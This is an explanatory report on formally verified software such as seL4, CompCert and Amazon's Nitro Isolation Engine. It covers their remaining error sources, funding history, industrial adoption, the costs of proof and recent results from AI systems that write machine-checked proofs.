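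The seL4 group responded with time protection, which makes the kernel responsible for keeping programs from affecting each other's speed. The kernel gives each security domain its own part of the larger caches and clears the smaller ones when it switches between domains. Clearing a cache can take longer if the previous program changed more data, so the kernel also waits until a fixed time before starting the next program.

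Proving that this works is hard because a processor's official description deliberately omits timing. In March 2026 Heiser described work on timing channels as still in progress. He also pointed to Rowhammer, an attack that reads the same memory locations so often that neighbouring bits change. It can break the assumption that memory keeps what the kernel stored there, and then none of the proofs apply.

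### A timing guarantee that lapsed

A car's brakes need the kernel to respond in time as well as correctly. In 2011 researchers worked out an upper limit on how long seL4 could take to respond, the first such result for a kernel that protects programs from one another. They considered every path through the kernel's machine code, added up the time each instruction could take and found the slowest path. To keep the limit from being needlessly high, they later proved how many times each loop could repeat and which paths the kernel could never take.

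seL4's timing analysis used a heavily modified version of a tool called Chronos. According to Sillitoe, Chronos lost its maintainers before the research had finished, and by about 2017 nobody could reproduce the analysis. Heiser gives another reason why the timing guarantee lapsed: Arm stopped publishing how long its processors' instructions take. The functional correctness proofs remained valid because they did not depend on Chronos or on instruction timings.

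Sillitoe and others are now rebuilding the analysis for the MCS version of seL4 on 64-bit RISC-V, using another tool, Heptane. The kernel has about 3,200 branch-free blocks of instructions. How long a block takes depends on what ran before it, so Heptane analyses each one separately for every chain of function calls that leads to it. That gave it 1.5 million blocks to analyse. At first the analysis never finished, because Heptane kept working on blocks before it had the results they depended on. After the researchers changed the order, it took about an hour.

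The first result, in July 2026, was about 21 million processor cycles, which would take 21 milliseconds at a billion cycles per second. That is a long time for a system that has to respond every tenth of a second. But the figure is a rough estimate, because the researchers used made-up instruction times and the same limit for every loop. Heiser had written in March that the group had "re-established" the analysis, but according to Sillitoe's slides, it still needs sound instruction times and proved loop limits before it can guarantee anything.

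### Where the remaining risk is

The table sorts the errors from the three studies that give counts. For CompCert, it includes only the eight that led to faulty output, not the handful of crashes:

| Study | Unproved code | Specifications and proofs | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, CompCert | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Fonseca and colleagues, distributed systems | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| Kobeissi, Cryspen's libraries | 9 | 4 | 0 |

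About 70% of these errors were in unproved code. The false proof in Cryspen's ML-KEM code is the closest case to a checked theorem failing while its assumptions hold. But Kobeissi treats all 13 flaws as failures at the boundary between what a machine has checked and what people trust. This suggests the proof relied on something unchecked.

Fonseca and colleagues explain why errors in proved code are so rare. One mistake by a programmer is enough to cause a failure in ordinary software, but in proved code there must also be a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, that happens to hide the first.

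seL4 offers a useful comparison, because the same developers maintain versions with and without proofs. Unlike the verified code, even mature unverified versions have had functional defects, including those for several processor cores, according to the seL4 Foundation. The developers still run hundreds of tests on every change. Some check the hardware assumptions, and others check whether the specification describes what users actually want.

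Proof therefore removed most of the errors that programmers make in complicated code, such as optimisations and protocols. The remaining errors are often in simpler code that nobody thought worth verifying, or in a specification that few people have checked. In the distributed systems, the parts that contained the errors usually totalled only a few hundred lines. Fonseca and colleagues built tests just for those parts, and the tests could detect 13 of the 16 errors.

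## Who paid for the proofs, and did the results change what people believed?

Governments paid for most of the work on seL4, CompCert and HACMS. In Australia and France, public research institutes supported small groups for years before the results had much commercial use. DARPA, by contrast, funded HACMS for a fixed period and wanted working vehicles that hackers could try to break into.

### Long support and fixed deadlines

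| Funder | Project | Period | Cost | Results along the way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NICTA, then CSIRO | seL4 | Until 2021 | About 22 person-years up to the 2009 proof | Proof in 2009, open-source release in 2014 |
| Inria | CompCert | Since about 2004 | 3 person-years by 2009, 6 by 2016 | Public release in 2008, commercial licence in 2014 |
| DARPA | HACMS air team | 2012 to 2017 | US$18 million | Milestones every few months, attacks after each 18-month phase |

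The US$18 million figure comes from Trustworthy Systems, one of the five organisations that shared the money over four and a half years. For the other two projects, labour is the best guide to cost. If a person-year cost US$200,000, a rate assumed only for comparison, the seL4 proof would have cost about US$4.4 million and the first CompCert proof about US$600,000.

NICTA took the biggest risk, because nobody had finished a proof of a general-purpose kernel when it began paying for seL4. A half-finished proof would have been worth little to anyone outside the field. NICTA also kept the team together after 2009, giving the team time to prove integrity and confidentiality.

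Inria needed less money for CompCert but just as much patience. It employs researchers in permanent posts, so Xavier Leroy could work on the compiler for years without showing a product before a grant ran out. French research grants supplemented the salaries. According to CompCert's news log, AbsInt agreed in June 2014 to sell and support the compiler under licence from Inria, about ten years after the project began. In March 2026, AbsInt completed the work needed for CompCert to count as evidence in certifying a flight computer for ATR passenger aircraft. This was the first time critical avionics software had earned certification credit from its compiler in this way.

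DARPA expected results much sooner. HACMS started in August 2012, and by November the Sydney group had delivered a formal specification of the platform for connecting software components. It delivered three more milestones by the following August. In January 2014 its eChronos system flew the quadcopter at a demonstration day, and in July 2015 the helicopter flew with seL4 on its mission computer.

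The short deadlines were realistic partly because other funders had already paid for the slowest work. HACMS could start with a verified kernel, whereas the KSOS engineers had to build and verify their own under one contract. Verisoft showed that long support doesn't guarantee success. With so few projects, it is hard to say which funding model works best, but HACMS would have been much harder without the other two.

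### Why CSIRO dropped its seL4 group

In mid-2015 CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, absorbed NICTA into its digital research arm, Data61. In May 2021 managers told staff that Data61 would concentrate on AI and drop the seL4 group. The wider restructuring put up to 70 jobs at risk, though CSIRO planned to create about 100 new ones. InnovationAus reported that the cuts came despite more than $100 million in extra funding for CSIRO's AI work.

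CSIRO gave different reasons to different audiences for dismantling the seL4 research group. A spokesperson quoted in iTnews' *Data61 dismantles research group behind seL4 secure OS* called the field mature and "now well supported outside the organisation". CSIRO told unions that Data61 would leave areas that lacked critical mass, were not at the scientific cutting edge or had too little market demand. Sadler's *CSIRO boss explains why seL4 team was dumped* reports that CSIRO's chief executive, Larry Marshall, told senators that seL4 was mature and open source, so it was hard to see how Australia could build an industry on it.

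Marshall also regretted an earlier deal in which the chip company Qualcomm paid a one-off fee, with no royalties, for a microkernel that went into two billion mobile devices. The deal dated from the early 2000s, so the kernel must have been older than seL4. It reached far more people than seL4 had, even though it had no proof.

Gernot Heiser, the group's leader, replied in a 2021 blog post, *Trustworthy Systems Research is Done*. He compared CSIRO's position to calling combustion engines a solved problem once one had powered a car. Nobody had verified seL4 on multiple processor cores or worked out how to prove that a real-time system built on it would meet its deadlines, and the group had no funding for either. The US Air Force had provided money for the group's work on timing leaks, but CSIRO returned it.

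In a second post, *Dishonest and Contradictory* (2021), Heiser asked how seL4 could be well supported elsewhere and also lack market demand. These claims are less contradictory than he suggests. CSIRO's letter to unions covered several research areas and joined its reasons with "and/or", so CSIRO may not have meant all of them to apply to seL4. Open-source software can also have many users without earning its developers much money. Heiser has a better case on critical mass, because the group still had the equivalent of about 20 full-time staff even after CSIRO had stopped replacing people who left.

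Nothing in CSIRO's explanation cast doubt on the proofs. Marshall doubted only that Australia could make money from them.

The University of New South Wales, which already employed some of the team, agreed to fund it until the end of 2021. According to Heiser, one industry partner cancelled a project worth millions of dollars after paying for most of it, and the university took over the other projects.

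### Sponsors, donations and a company

Data61 launched the seL4 Foundation in 2020 to promote the kernel and fund its development. The Foundation began under the Linux Foundation and is now an independent non-profit association in Switzerland. Proofcraft, the company behind the latest seL4 proofs, sells verification work and support. June Andronick, who worked on the original proof, is chief executive of both the Foundation and Proofcraft.

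The proof of MCS, the real-time variant of seL4, had no single large funder and advanced in stages. The seL4 Foundation paid Proofcraft to begin proving that the C code matched the design. A donation from a member company, XCalibyte, then paid for a framework that set out the theorems needed for the kernel's C functions and how they fitted together. The Foundation's announcement of this step, *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, appealed for money to finish the proof. Proofcraft completed the proof for RISC-V processors in 2026, and DARPA is paying for the version for 64-bit Arm.

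A framework of theorems helps the people writing the proof, but users get no guarantee until someone has proved the theorems. NICTA could pay for the whole job and wait, whereas a donor pays for one stage and has to hope that somebody else will pay for the next.

Public agencies still provide much of the money. The Australian Research Council helped pay for seL4's security proofs on RISC-V. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has supported the Sydney group's research since 2022. The seL4 Foundation says the Centre also paid for a new website and documentation. Germany's cybersecurity innovation agency, the Cyberagentur, is funding five projects on formally verified computing, two of which include improvements to seL4.

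### DARPA after HACMS

DARPA funded several programmes that built on HACMS. CASE aimed to design security into vehicles from the start, whereas HACMS had mostly rebuilt existing ones. SafeDocs dealt with parsers. Its researchers wrote machine-readable descriptions of the rules that real documents follow, and built kits for making verified parsers.

DARPA's PROVERS programme, which is still running in 2026, is meant to let ordinary engineers use formal methods. Like HACMS, it has a red team, and a separate research centre measures the results. According to DARPA's *PROVERS* page, the programme runs for 42 months in three phases and aims to reduce the work of repairing proofs when software changes. Those repairs had sometimes taken the seL4 team a lot of effort. One PROVERS contract was worth $6 million, according to RTTNews' *BAE Systems gets 6 mln contract from Department of Defense*.

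Collins Aerospace, the successor to Rockwell Collins, leads another PROVERS team. In 2025 it ran its existing software for controlling groups of drones, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4. Collins Aerospace (2025) reports that the software completed a surveillance mission in a simulation that included real hardware. Running existing software in a virtual machine was only the first step of the method used on the helicopter.

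A year later, the team's *Neuro-Symbolic Natural Language Requirements to Verified Implementations for Model-Based Systems Engineering* (Tahat, Hardin and colleagues, 2026) still listed trouble with scaling to real systems, tools designed for experts, a lack of commercial support and a shortage of people who can write formal specifications. The team tested an AI assistant on the temperature controls of an infant incubator. From 37 pages of English requirements, it produced more than 40 formal contracts for the components. However, the team had developed the assistant's instructions on the same example and had not yet tried it on a customer's system.

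PROVERS has also helped with code already in use. Galois and DornerWorks, an engineering company, needed to verify the network driver in a deployed system on a tight budget. They kept the existing C driver and used CN, a checking tool that Cambridge researchers created and that matured during PROVERS. Galois's Gus O'Hanley describes the work in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026). The team verified the driver and a model of the device but replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had only minimal specifications.

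### What people expected before 2009

The Orange Book left proofs about source code for the future, and the UCLA group wanted better tools first. De Millo and colleagues doubted that anyone would have good reason to believe even a finished proof.

These doubts lasted for decades. DARPA's *Revolutionizing Cyber Resiliency for Military Systems* says that people largely considered formal methods "merely theoretical" and that computer science students rarely learned them. But DARPA wrote this after HACMS had succeeded, when it had a reason to emphasise how much opinion had changed.

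The German government, NICTA and Inria all funded verification projects before they had results. Their optimism can't have come from the finished proofs, though those proofs may have persuaded others.

### Which changes came from the proofs?

HACMS is the clearest case of the proofs changing what people believed, since its managers credited seL4 and CompCert with persuading DARPA to fund it. They were in a good position to know, but they wrote this after the programme had gone well. DARPA later explained that formal methods had become practical because of faster processors, better proof assistants, more automation and the decision to write code and proofs together, without singling out either proof. The two explanations are compatible, because seL4 and CompCert also relied on most of these advances and showed that they were enough to make formal methods practical.

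HACMS then influenced Congress. The defence authorisation act passed in 2018 told the Defense Department to study programming methods developed under programmes such as HACMS. Fisher attributes the clause to the programme's success, which is plausible because the act mentions HACMS by name. But the clause did not require the military to buy verified software.

The proofs' influence on other researchers is harder to trace. In 2016, members of the Sydney group published Cogent, a system for building verified file systems, which grew out of their HACMS work. Cogent is clearly linked to seL4, but this group already believed in verification. Yale's CertiKOS kernel, also from 2016, is better evidence that the idea had spread. The Yale team could learn from seL4's example, but it also had mature proof assistants and might have tried to verify a kernel even without that example.

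Companies often had their own reasons for adopting verified code. Mozilla, Google and Amazon often got faster cryptography by doing so. Adam Langley gave up on formal methods for his Curve25519 code five years after the seL4 proof. He needed tools that worked on his own problem, and the kernel proof did not provide them. HACMS had some commercial effect, since Galois says it helped lead to two spin-off companies, Tangram Flex and ExistX.

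In February 2024, almost seven years after HACMS ended, the White House published *Back to the Building Blocks*, a report that urged software makers to use memory-safe languages and also recommended formal methods. By then, memory errors had caused so many security failures that the government had ample reason to give such advice even if no kernel had been verified. Anjana Rajan, a former Assistant National Cyber Director at the White House, gave a keynote at the 2026 seL4 Summit. In her abstract, she described verified components such as seL4 as a "hard-won foundation" but warned that a system built from correct parts can still behave unpredictably. Her talk shows that a former official took seL4 seriously by 2026, but not that seL4 influenced the 2024 advice.

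DARPA's award to HACMS shows that the agency was proud of its own programme, but not that anyone outside DARPA had changed their mind. In December 2023 the agency gave HACMS its Game Changer award, which honours the programme judged to have had the most impact ten years on. Galois' *HACMS Receives Prestigious DARPA "Game Changer" Award* lists the recipients as the programme's three managers, Kathleen Fisher, John Launchbury and Ray Richards. Fisher was by then the director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office.

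### Specialists and buyers

CompCert clearly impressed specialists. It won a Microsoft Research award for verified software in 2012 and two prizes from the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, in 2022 and 2023. One of these, the Software System Award, recognises lasting influence and can consider commercial acceptance. But the prize committees didn't have to pay for CompCert, train engineers to use it or answer for it if it failed.

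Buyers moved more slowly. When the second phase of HACMS ended, Computerworld reported that talks with Australia's military and police about drones protected by seL4 were still at a very early stage. In a July 2026 abstract for CAV's verification workshop *Formal Reasoning for Compositional Systems Engineering (FORCE)*, Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace wrote that big technology companies were using formal methods at scale but that defence and aerospace companies still faced barriers. HACMS had demonstrated its technology to both industries, so a lack of evidence that it could work was probably not their main obstacle.

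The NCSC is an important exception. It began studying seL4 in 2016 to see how the kernel's guarantees fitted its process for assessing secure systems. It then invested in seL4 and worked on products and systems that use it. The guarantees of a particular proof do seem to have influenced this customer. But the NCSC, unlike most buyers, has its own security experts.

The organisers of a panel at the 2026 summit described a deadlock in which companies won't invest in better tools and training without a market, the market won't grow until regulators require formal verification, and regulators won't require it until the tools improve and more people are trained. Martin Dehnel-Wild, whose company Kry10 sells an operating system based on seL4, puts more of the blame on his own field. He thinks researchers promised too much, built tools that are painful to use and stayed in the laboratory when they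 should have been helping customers.

Some regulators may now be changing their position. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act sets security rules for digital products, and companies that follow its official standards can assume that they comply. The draft standard for operating systems originally did not mention formal verification, so a company with a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan for memory errors. Andronick proposed adding formal proof of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to reduce security risks, and the drafters accepted all three. seL4 has proofs of these properties, and Andronick runs a company that sells such proofs, so the change reflects lobbying as well as a change of mind. The standard was not yet final when she reported this in 2026, and the Act will apply in full from December 2027.

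## Where is verified software used, and what keeps it out of the rest?

By 2026 people could buy an electric car with seL4 inside or rent a cloud server whose isolation layer has a machine-checked proof. Apart from cryptographic code, though, the list of verified products in service is short, and many of the best-known projects are still trials or prototypes:

| Software | Use | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
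| seL4 | NIO's electric cars | On sale since 2024 |
| seL4 | National security systems | In service |
| seL4 | SureVoice, an aircraft-to-ground communication system | Commercial product |
| seL4 | ABB's control systems for energy and transport | Evaluation |
| seL4 | Throwbot 3, a small robot that police and soldiers throw into dangerous places | Demonstration |
| seL4 | Atoll, a cloud platform from the company Neutrality | In development |
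| CompCert | MTU's controls for emergency generators at nuclear plants | Qualified for use |
| CompCert | A flight computer for ATR 42/72 aircraft | Qualified in early 2026 |
| CompCert | Airbus flight control software | Trial, published in 2012 |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Amazon's Graviton5 cloud servers | In service since June 2026 |

Heiser reports the three seL4 products in service, and the seL4 Foundation's programme for its September 2026 summit lists the ABB and Throwbot projects. The French company Prove & Run also sells a verified microkernel, ProvenCore, for connected devices.

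A product that contains seL4 doesn't necessarily have a verified kernel, because the proofs cover only certain single-core configurations and car computers often have several cores. Heiser doesn't say which configuration NIO uses.

### What a proved compiler lets a developer skip

CompCert's main customers need a regulator to approve their software. In civil aviation, the DO-178 standard sets the rules and puts flight controls in level A, its strictest class. The developer has to show that the object code, the instructions the processor runs, meets detailed requirements, which is hard when the developer can't see how the compiler produced that code.

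Airbus dealt with this by making its compiler predictable, as Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues explain in *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*. Engineers draw the flight control laws as diagrams using a limited set of symbols, such as one for absolute value. A program turns each symbol into the same few lines of C every time. With optimisation off, the compiler turns those lines into a constant pattern of instructions, so engineers can check each pattern once instead of checking every diagram after every compilation. An optimising compiler would break this method because, when two symbols share a calculation, it may generate code for the calculation only once, and the second symbol's instructions would no longer match the pattern.

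Level A also requires tests showing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program checks "owner = user and the file is open", three cases are enough: both conditions true, only the first true, and only the second true. Engineers who measure test coverage on the source code must also show that the compiler hasn't added untested instructions, such as a hidden check on array positions.

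Certification credit is a regulator's acceptance of the use of a tool as evidence for some of these requirements, which lets the developer drop, reduce or automate the work that would otherwise supply the evidence. According to AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026), CompCert's credit lets a proof about the source code replace some tests of whether the object code meets its detailed requirements and copes with abnormal conditions, because the compiler preserves properties of the source. The developer still has to show that the source code is right and that the software works on the real computer. AbsInt gives no figure for the tests saved, and the qualification was a "huge effort", according to CompCert's news page.

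The nuclear industry accepted CompCert earlier. MTU makes diesel engines that power a nuclear plant's control and cooling systems if the electricity grid fails. New bugs kept turning up in its old compiler, and the engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code. Leroy and colleagues, writing with MTU engineers in 2018, describe how the company qualified CompCert under the nuclear software standard IEC 60880:

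- For the unproved preprocessor, MTU used a test suite and strict rules about which features programmers could use.
- For the compiler itself, it relied mainly on the proof, with a public test suite as a supplement.
- For the assembler and linker, it used Valex to compare the finished program with CompCert's output.
- For the source code, it used an analyser called Astrée to rule out undefined behaviour, which CompCert's theorem doesn't cover.

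MTU had to change its C code in only one place, though its engineers also had to write some interrupt handling in assembly. The estimated worst-case load on the processor fell by 28%, and the program needed about 40% less stack memory. MTU had kept optimisation off in its old compiler because it did not trust that compiler, so the gains came mostly from turning optimisation on.

Regulators still want a compiler tested even if it has been proved correct. AbsInt runs a commercial test suite, SuperTest, on CompCert. AbsInt's chief executive didn't expect to find bugs in the proved code, but he wanted more confidence that CompCert's formal description of C was correct.

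### Verified isolation in Amazon's cloud

Amazon Web Services rents out virtual machines, and several customers' machines may share one physical computer. A program called a hypervisor keeps them apart. Amazon moved the part that does this into a small separate component, the Nitro Isolation Engine. The rest of the hypervisor can't reach a customer's memory directly and has to go through the engine. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* says that this split, and using only a subset of the programming language Rust, made it possible to prove that the engine keeps virtual machines isolated. According to Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, the engine became available in June 2026 on all virtual machines that use Graviton5, a processor Amazon designed.

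The proof resembles seL4's. Chong, Dockins and colleagues wrote about 330,000 lines of Isabelle/HOL models and proofs, which establish functional correctness, confidentiality and integrity. The proofs cover the main operations for creating, running and shutting down a virtual machine. They don't yet cover the virtual interrupt controller or the management of PCI devices such as network cards, and they cover only some of the fault-handling code. They also assume that the Rust compiler and the hardware are correct.

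The proof for Amazon's Nitro covers only part of one component, so Amazon overstates the result when it calls Nitro "the first formally verified cloud hypervisor". InfoQ (2026) called the result a stronger guarantee than any competing cloud offers, but in June Amazon was still only planning to let outsiders inspect the code and proofs.

Even so, the engine is the best evidence that verified software can spread beyond niches. HubSpot, which sells marketing software, runs ordinary databases on these servers. InfoQ (2026) reported in January that Graviton processors made up more than half of the new processor capacity Amazon was adding, although that figure includes older generations without the engine. Verification reached this mass market by covering only a very small part of the machine, and customers' operating systems, databases and own programs are still unverified.

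Amazon was unusually well placed to do this because it designs the processor, writes the hypervisor and can spread the cost over millions of customers. It also didn't have to invent the methods. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, says the work builds on decades of advances in theorem proving and program verification, much of which governments had paid for.

### The price of a verified line

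*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014) compares the cost per line of code of seL4 with that of conventional ways of making software highly secure. The comparison uses EAL6, the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying secure products. EAL6 requires a partly formal model of the design and only an informal argument that the code matches it.

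| Work | US$ per line | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| seL4's functional correctness proof | 362 | 2014 |
| seL4's security proofs | 78 | 2014 |
| A similar proof by a team that already has the methods | About 200, estimated | 2014 |
| Conventional development and certification to EAL6 | 1,000, rule of thumb | 2014 |
| Conventional certification, in the 2009 seL4 paper | 10,000, rule of thumb | 2009 |

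Three of the six people who wrote the 2014 paper worked on seL4, and the other three worked for General Dynamics, which was building products on such kernels, so they all had good reason to make proofs look affordable. The comparison is also uneven, because the $1,000 covers design, coding and certification, while the $440 for seL4 covers only proofs. The two rules of thumb are so far apart that neither deserves much weight. AI tools may have lowered the cost of proofs since then.

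### When a proof pays for itself

Suppose a company has a component of 10,000 lines, slightly larger than seL4 was in 2009, and is deciding whether to verify it. At $440 a line the proof costs $4.4 million, and at $200 a line it costs $2 million. The proof is worth buying if:

```
chance that the proof prevents a failure × cost of that failure  >  cost of the proof
```

The table shows how expensive the failure must be for the company to break even:

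| Chance that the proof prevents a failure | Proof costs $4.4 million | Proof costs $2 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $44 million | $20 million |
| 1% | $440 million | $200 million |
| 0.1% | $4.4 billion | $2 billion |

A bug in a car, unlike one in a shop's discount codes, might cost as much as a $4.4 million proof. If each of the 1.4 million repairs after the Jeep hack cost $100, a figure assumed only for this example, the recall cost $140 million. The proof would have been worth buying if it had at least a 3.1% chance of preventing the recall.

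The number of copies matters too. The same proof costs $4.40 per car when spread over a million cars, but $44,000 per machine when spread over a hundred industrial machines. Heiser similarly thinks that seL4's proof could be justified only for such a reusable piece of software.

The calculation is very different if the component needs a high security rating anyway. By the 2014 rule of thumb, the conventional route to EAL6 would cost $10 million. Potts and colleagues estimate that ordinary software of this kind costs roughly $200 a line to write. Writing the component at that price and proving it for another $440 a line would cost $6.4 million, plus the certifier's fees. The proof might save money even if it never prevented a failure.

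However, these estimates leave out maintenance. One change to seL4 took a person-year to verify. One such change a year would add $2 million over a decade at the rate assumed earlier. The estimates also can't be scaled up in proportion to the size of a system, because proofs tend to grow with the square of the specification's size. And they assume the company itself pays for failures. If its customers bear most of the loss, a proof may not be worthwhile for the company even when it would benefit society as a whole.

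### Drivers, processor cores and people

A company that wants to use seL4 has to find or build its own file system, networking and device drivers. Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes". His group's LionsOS supplies many of the missing parts. A second-year student wrote its driver for one Ethernet controller, which has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver. LionsOS can also run unmodified Linux drivers in virtual machines, but this is slower, and anything that relies on such a driver depends on a lot of Linux code being correct.

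Verifying a driver is harder than writing one because it requires a precise description of how the device behaves, and manufacturers' datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. In one project, the Sydney group derives this description from the hardware design, which it can do because it uses its own open-source chip.

Multicore processors cause a different problem. The standard multicore version of seL4 is unverified and uses a lock that lets only one core at a time run inside the kernel. In the group's measurements, the lock made critical operations take about 50% longer. The group therefore favours running a separate copy of the kernel on each core, and verification of that design is under way. Other projects have already produced multicore proofs. Yale's CertiKOS had one in 2016, and Columbia Engineering (2021) announced SeKVM, a hypervisor with a security proof for multiprocessor machines.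 The remaining difficulty is producing such proofs for kernels that companies already use.

Requirements also keep changing. Europe's Cyber Resilience Act obliges manufacturers to supply security updates throughout a product's long life, which is awkward for a company like ABB, whose safety functions need certifying. ABB has been testing a seL4-based design that lets it update less critical software without disturbing the certified parts. Potts and colleagues argue that proofs make change easier, because engineers can rerun them and see immediately whether a change has broken a guarantee. Rerunning a proof is better than repeating a review by hand, but if it fails, someone still has to repair it.

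Few people know how to do this work. According to Heiser, most successful seL4 products came from companies that worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of their university. The Trusted Computing Center of Excellence, an American group that promotes verified software, says that many colleges teach the underlying theory but that no curriculum seems designed to prepare students to use formal methods.

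Buyers can't easily tell how thoroughly software has been verified. More than 275 million cars contain QNX, a commercial microkernel without a proof like seL4's, and a driver would notice no difference between the two on a normal day. The word "verified" doesn't help much. Potts and colleagues complain that people use it for anything from checking one property of a very abstract model with an unreliable tool to proving the machine code correct. They recommend that anyone claiming verification state exactly what they proved and under which assumptions. Amazon's announcement does this fairly well in the body, despite its headline claim.

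### Cheaper kinds of protection

For most software, a company can probably get more safety for its money from methods other than verification. Memory-safe languages such as Rust prevent most errors in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't, without requiring a proof. But like Ivory in HACMS, they don't prevent logic errors, such as a read_file with its ownership test reversed.

Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for failures. Csmith tested C compilers in a similar way, and nobody had to write a compiler specification first. Chong and colleagues agree that code review, testing and fuzzing give strong assurance, but these methods can't try every path through a hypervisor, and an attacker needs only one path that they missed.

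Sandboxing confines a program so that it can do little damage if hackers take it over. An unverified microkernel already gives much of this benefit, because it keeps drivers and applications apart. But Heiser points out that critical vulnerabilities have turned up in the commercial microkernels QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. A flaw in the microkernel can expose everything it isolates, so a proof is worth more there than in the programs it confines.

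Formal verification works well alongside Rust and testing. Amazon wrote its isolation engine in Rust and still tests it heavily, partly because the proof doesn't cover all of it yet. A satellite platform from MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Air Force Research Laboratory runs Rust components on seL4. DornerWorks is adding a virtual machine for older flight software, so satellite builders can replace it gradually, as Boeing did with the old code on its helicopter.

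## Is AI making proofs cheap enough to change this?

AI has made proofs much less work to write, but verifying most software still takes too much work. In 2026, small teams using AI agents (language models that can run tools and work through many steps on their own) finished proofs in weeks that they had expected to take months or years by hand. The agents did worse on large projects when nobody had already broken the proof into lemmas, and people still had to decide what to prove.

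### Why proof suits language models

Language models make mistakes, but a proof assistant catches the ones in proofs automatically, because its logical kernel rejects any proof with an invalid step. A model can therefore try many times and needs to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and the attempts are independent, fifty attempts have a 92% chance of producing a proof. In most other kinds of work, such as drafting legal contracts, a person would have to check each attempt.

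Most systems add feedback between attempts:

1. The model receives a statement, with the definitions and lemmas it may need, and writes a proof.
2. The proof assistant checks the proof.
3. If a step fails, the proof assistant returns an error message, often with a list of what remains to prove.
4. The model repairs the proof and tries again, until a proof passes or the budget runs out.

Suppose a model has to prove B ∧ A from A ∧ B, and its first attempt uses a lemma called "and_swap". If the library has no such lemma, the model gets an error message identifying the missing lemma and might split the goal into two parts instead.

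This simple loop works well in mathematics. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's AlphaProof Nexus solves decades-old math problems* reports that AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of the 353 open Erdős problems it attempted. Its designers had added a specialised prover and a method for ranking half-finished proofs. They later found that a language model with only Lean's error messages could also prove all nine, at a higher cost on the hardest ones.

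The proof assistant's kernel has to check the proof. Lean's option for running compiled code skips this check, and *The rank of 3x3 matrix multiplication over F2 is 23* (2026) describes a toy example in which Lean accepted a proof of False because the compiled code was outdated.

### Proving seL4's theorems again

seL4's proofs contain about 20,000 theorems and lemmas, which makes them a useful test for AI provers. Researchers hide the human proof of a theorem and ask a model for a new one.

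*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a theorem that if every pointer in the kernel leads to a real object, this is still true after the kernel swaps two valid capabilities. The human proof has three short steps. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 both recognised the type of problem, but they misused a tactic specific to seL4 and cited lemmas that didn't exist. Giving them several rounds of error messages did not help.

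Training a model on seL4's own proofs works better. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started with a coding model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), small enough for a company to run on its own machines. They trained it on about 200,000 explanations of single proof steps, leaving out the theorems used for testing. The trained model, AutoReal-Prover, writes a whole proof in one pass without seeing any error messages. It proved 341 of 660 seL4 theorems (51.67%).

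The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems that He and colleagues describe as relatively easy. The real improvement may therefore be larger than the difference between the two percentages.

The system that He and colleagues presented in July 2026 searches for a proof one step at a time:

1. A small trained model suggests several possible next steps.
2. Fixed rules try to repair any step that Isabelle rejects.
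3. Two testing tools look for counterexamples to what remains. If they find one, the remaining statement is false, so the search abandons that branch.
4. The search continues from the branch with the highest score from the model.
5. If all this fails, Sledgehammer tries to finish the proof.

The system proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in an seL4 benchmark called FVEL. An earlier trained model had proved only 88 of the 1,077 in its test set. Experts working with the system did 79.8% less proof writing on average.

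These tests leave out much of what made seL4 difficult. Somebody had already stated each theorem correctly and proved the lemmas leading up to it. The original team had to discover those statements, including the invariants that took up most of its work.

### When nobody supplies the lemmas

*SeVerus* (2026) measures how agents cope with less help. It takes finished proofs about programs in Rust, removes more and more of the supporting lemmas, and asks agents to rebuild what is missing. On three small projects, the two strongest agents, Sol and Luna, rebuilt the entire proof. They had more trouble with larger ones:

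| Project | Lemmas in the original proof | What Sol and Luna rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| TLA-RS | 180 | About 160 |
| NRKernel | 153 | 47 and 42 |
| Anvil | 655 | The final theorem, but only with nearly all the lemmas supplied |

Each attempt had a limit of $5, and nearly all of Sol's failures reached it, so a larger budget might have produced better results.

AI can already prove many single lemmas cheaply. In *ProofCoder* (2026), a system using Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 55.5% of 200 lemmas from a software verification competition, at an average cost of $0.52. At that price, one attempt at each of seL4's 20,000 theorems and lemmas would cost about $10,000, compared with $4.4 million for the original proof at the rate assumed earlier. The real cost would be higher, because nearly half of the competition lemmas went unproved and seL4's lemmas may be harder. Someone would also have to work out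 which statements to prove.

The results can also be uneven. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) reports 1,054 accepted proofs about Rust code, with a median length of 104 lines. One 55-line program needed a 1,167-line proof, but a theorem about merge sort, a standard exercise for programming students, remained unresolved.

People working with agents have finished much larger projects. Ilya Sergey, a computer scientist in Singapore, verified the part of the Move programming language that controls how programs borrow access to data. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, this took 39,000 lines and 27 working days, compared with an estimated five to six months without AI. If that estimate is right, AI made the work four or five times faster. Claude repaired proofs and handled routine cases, but Sergey still had to find the new proof strategies.

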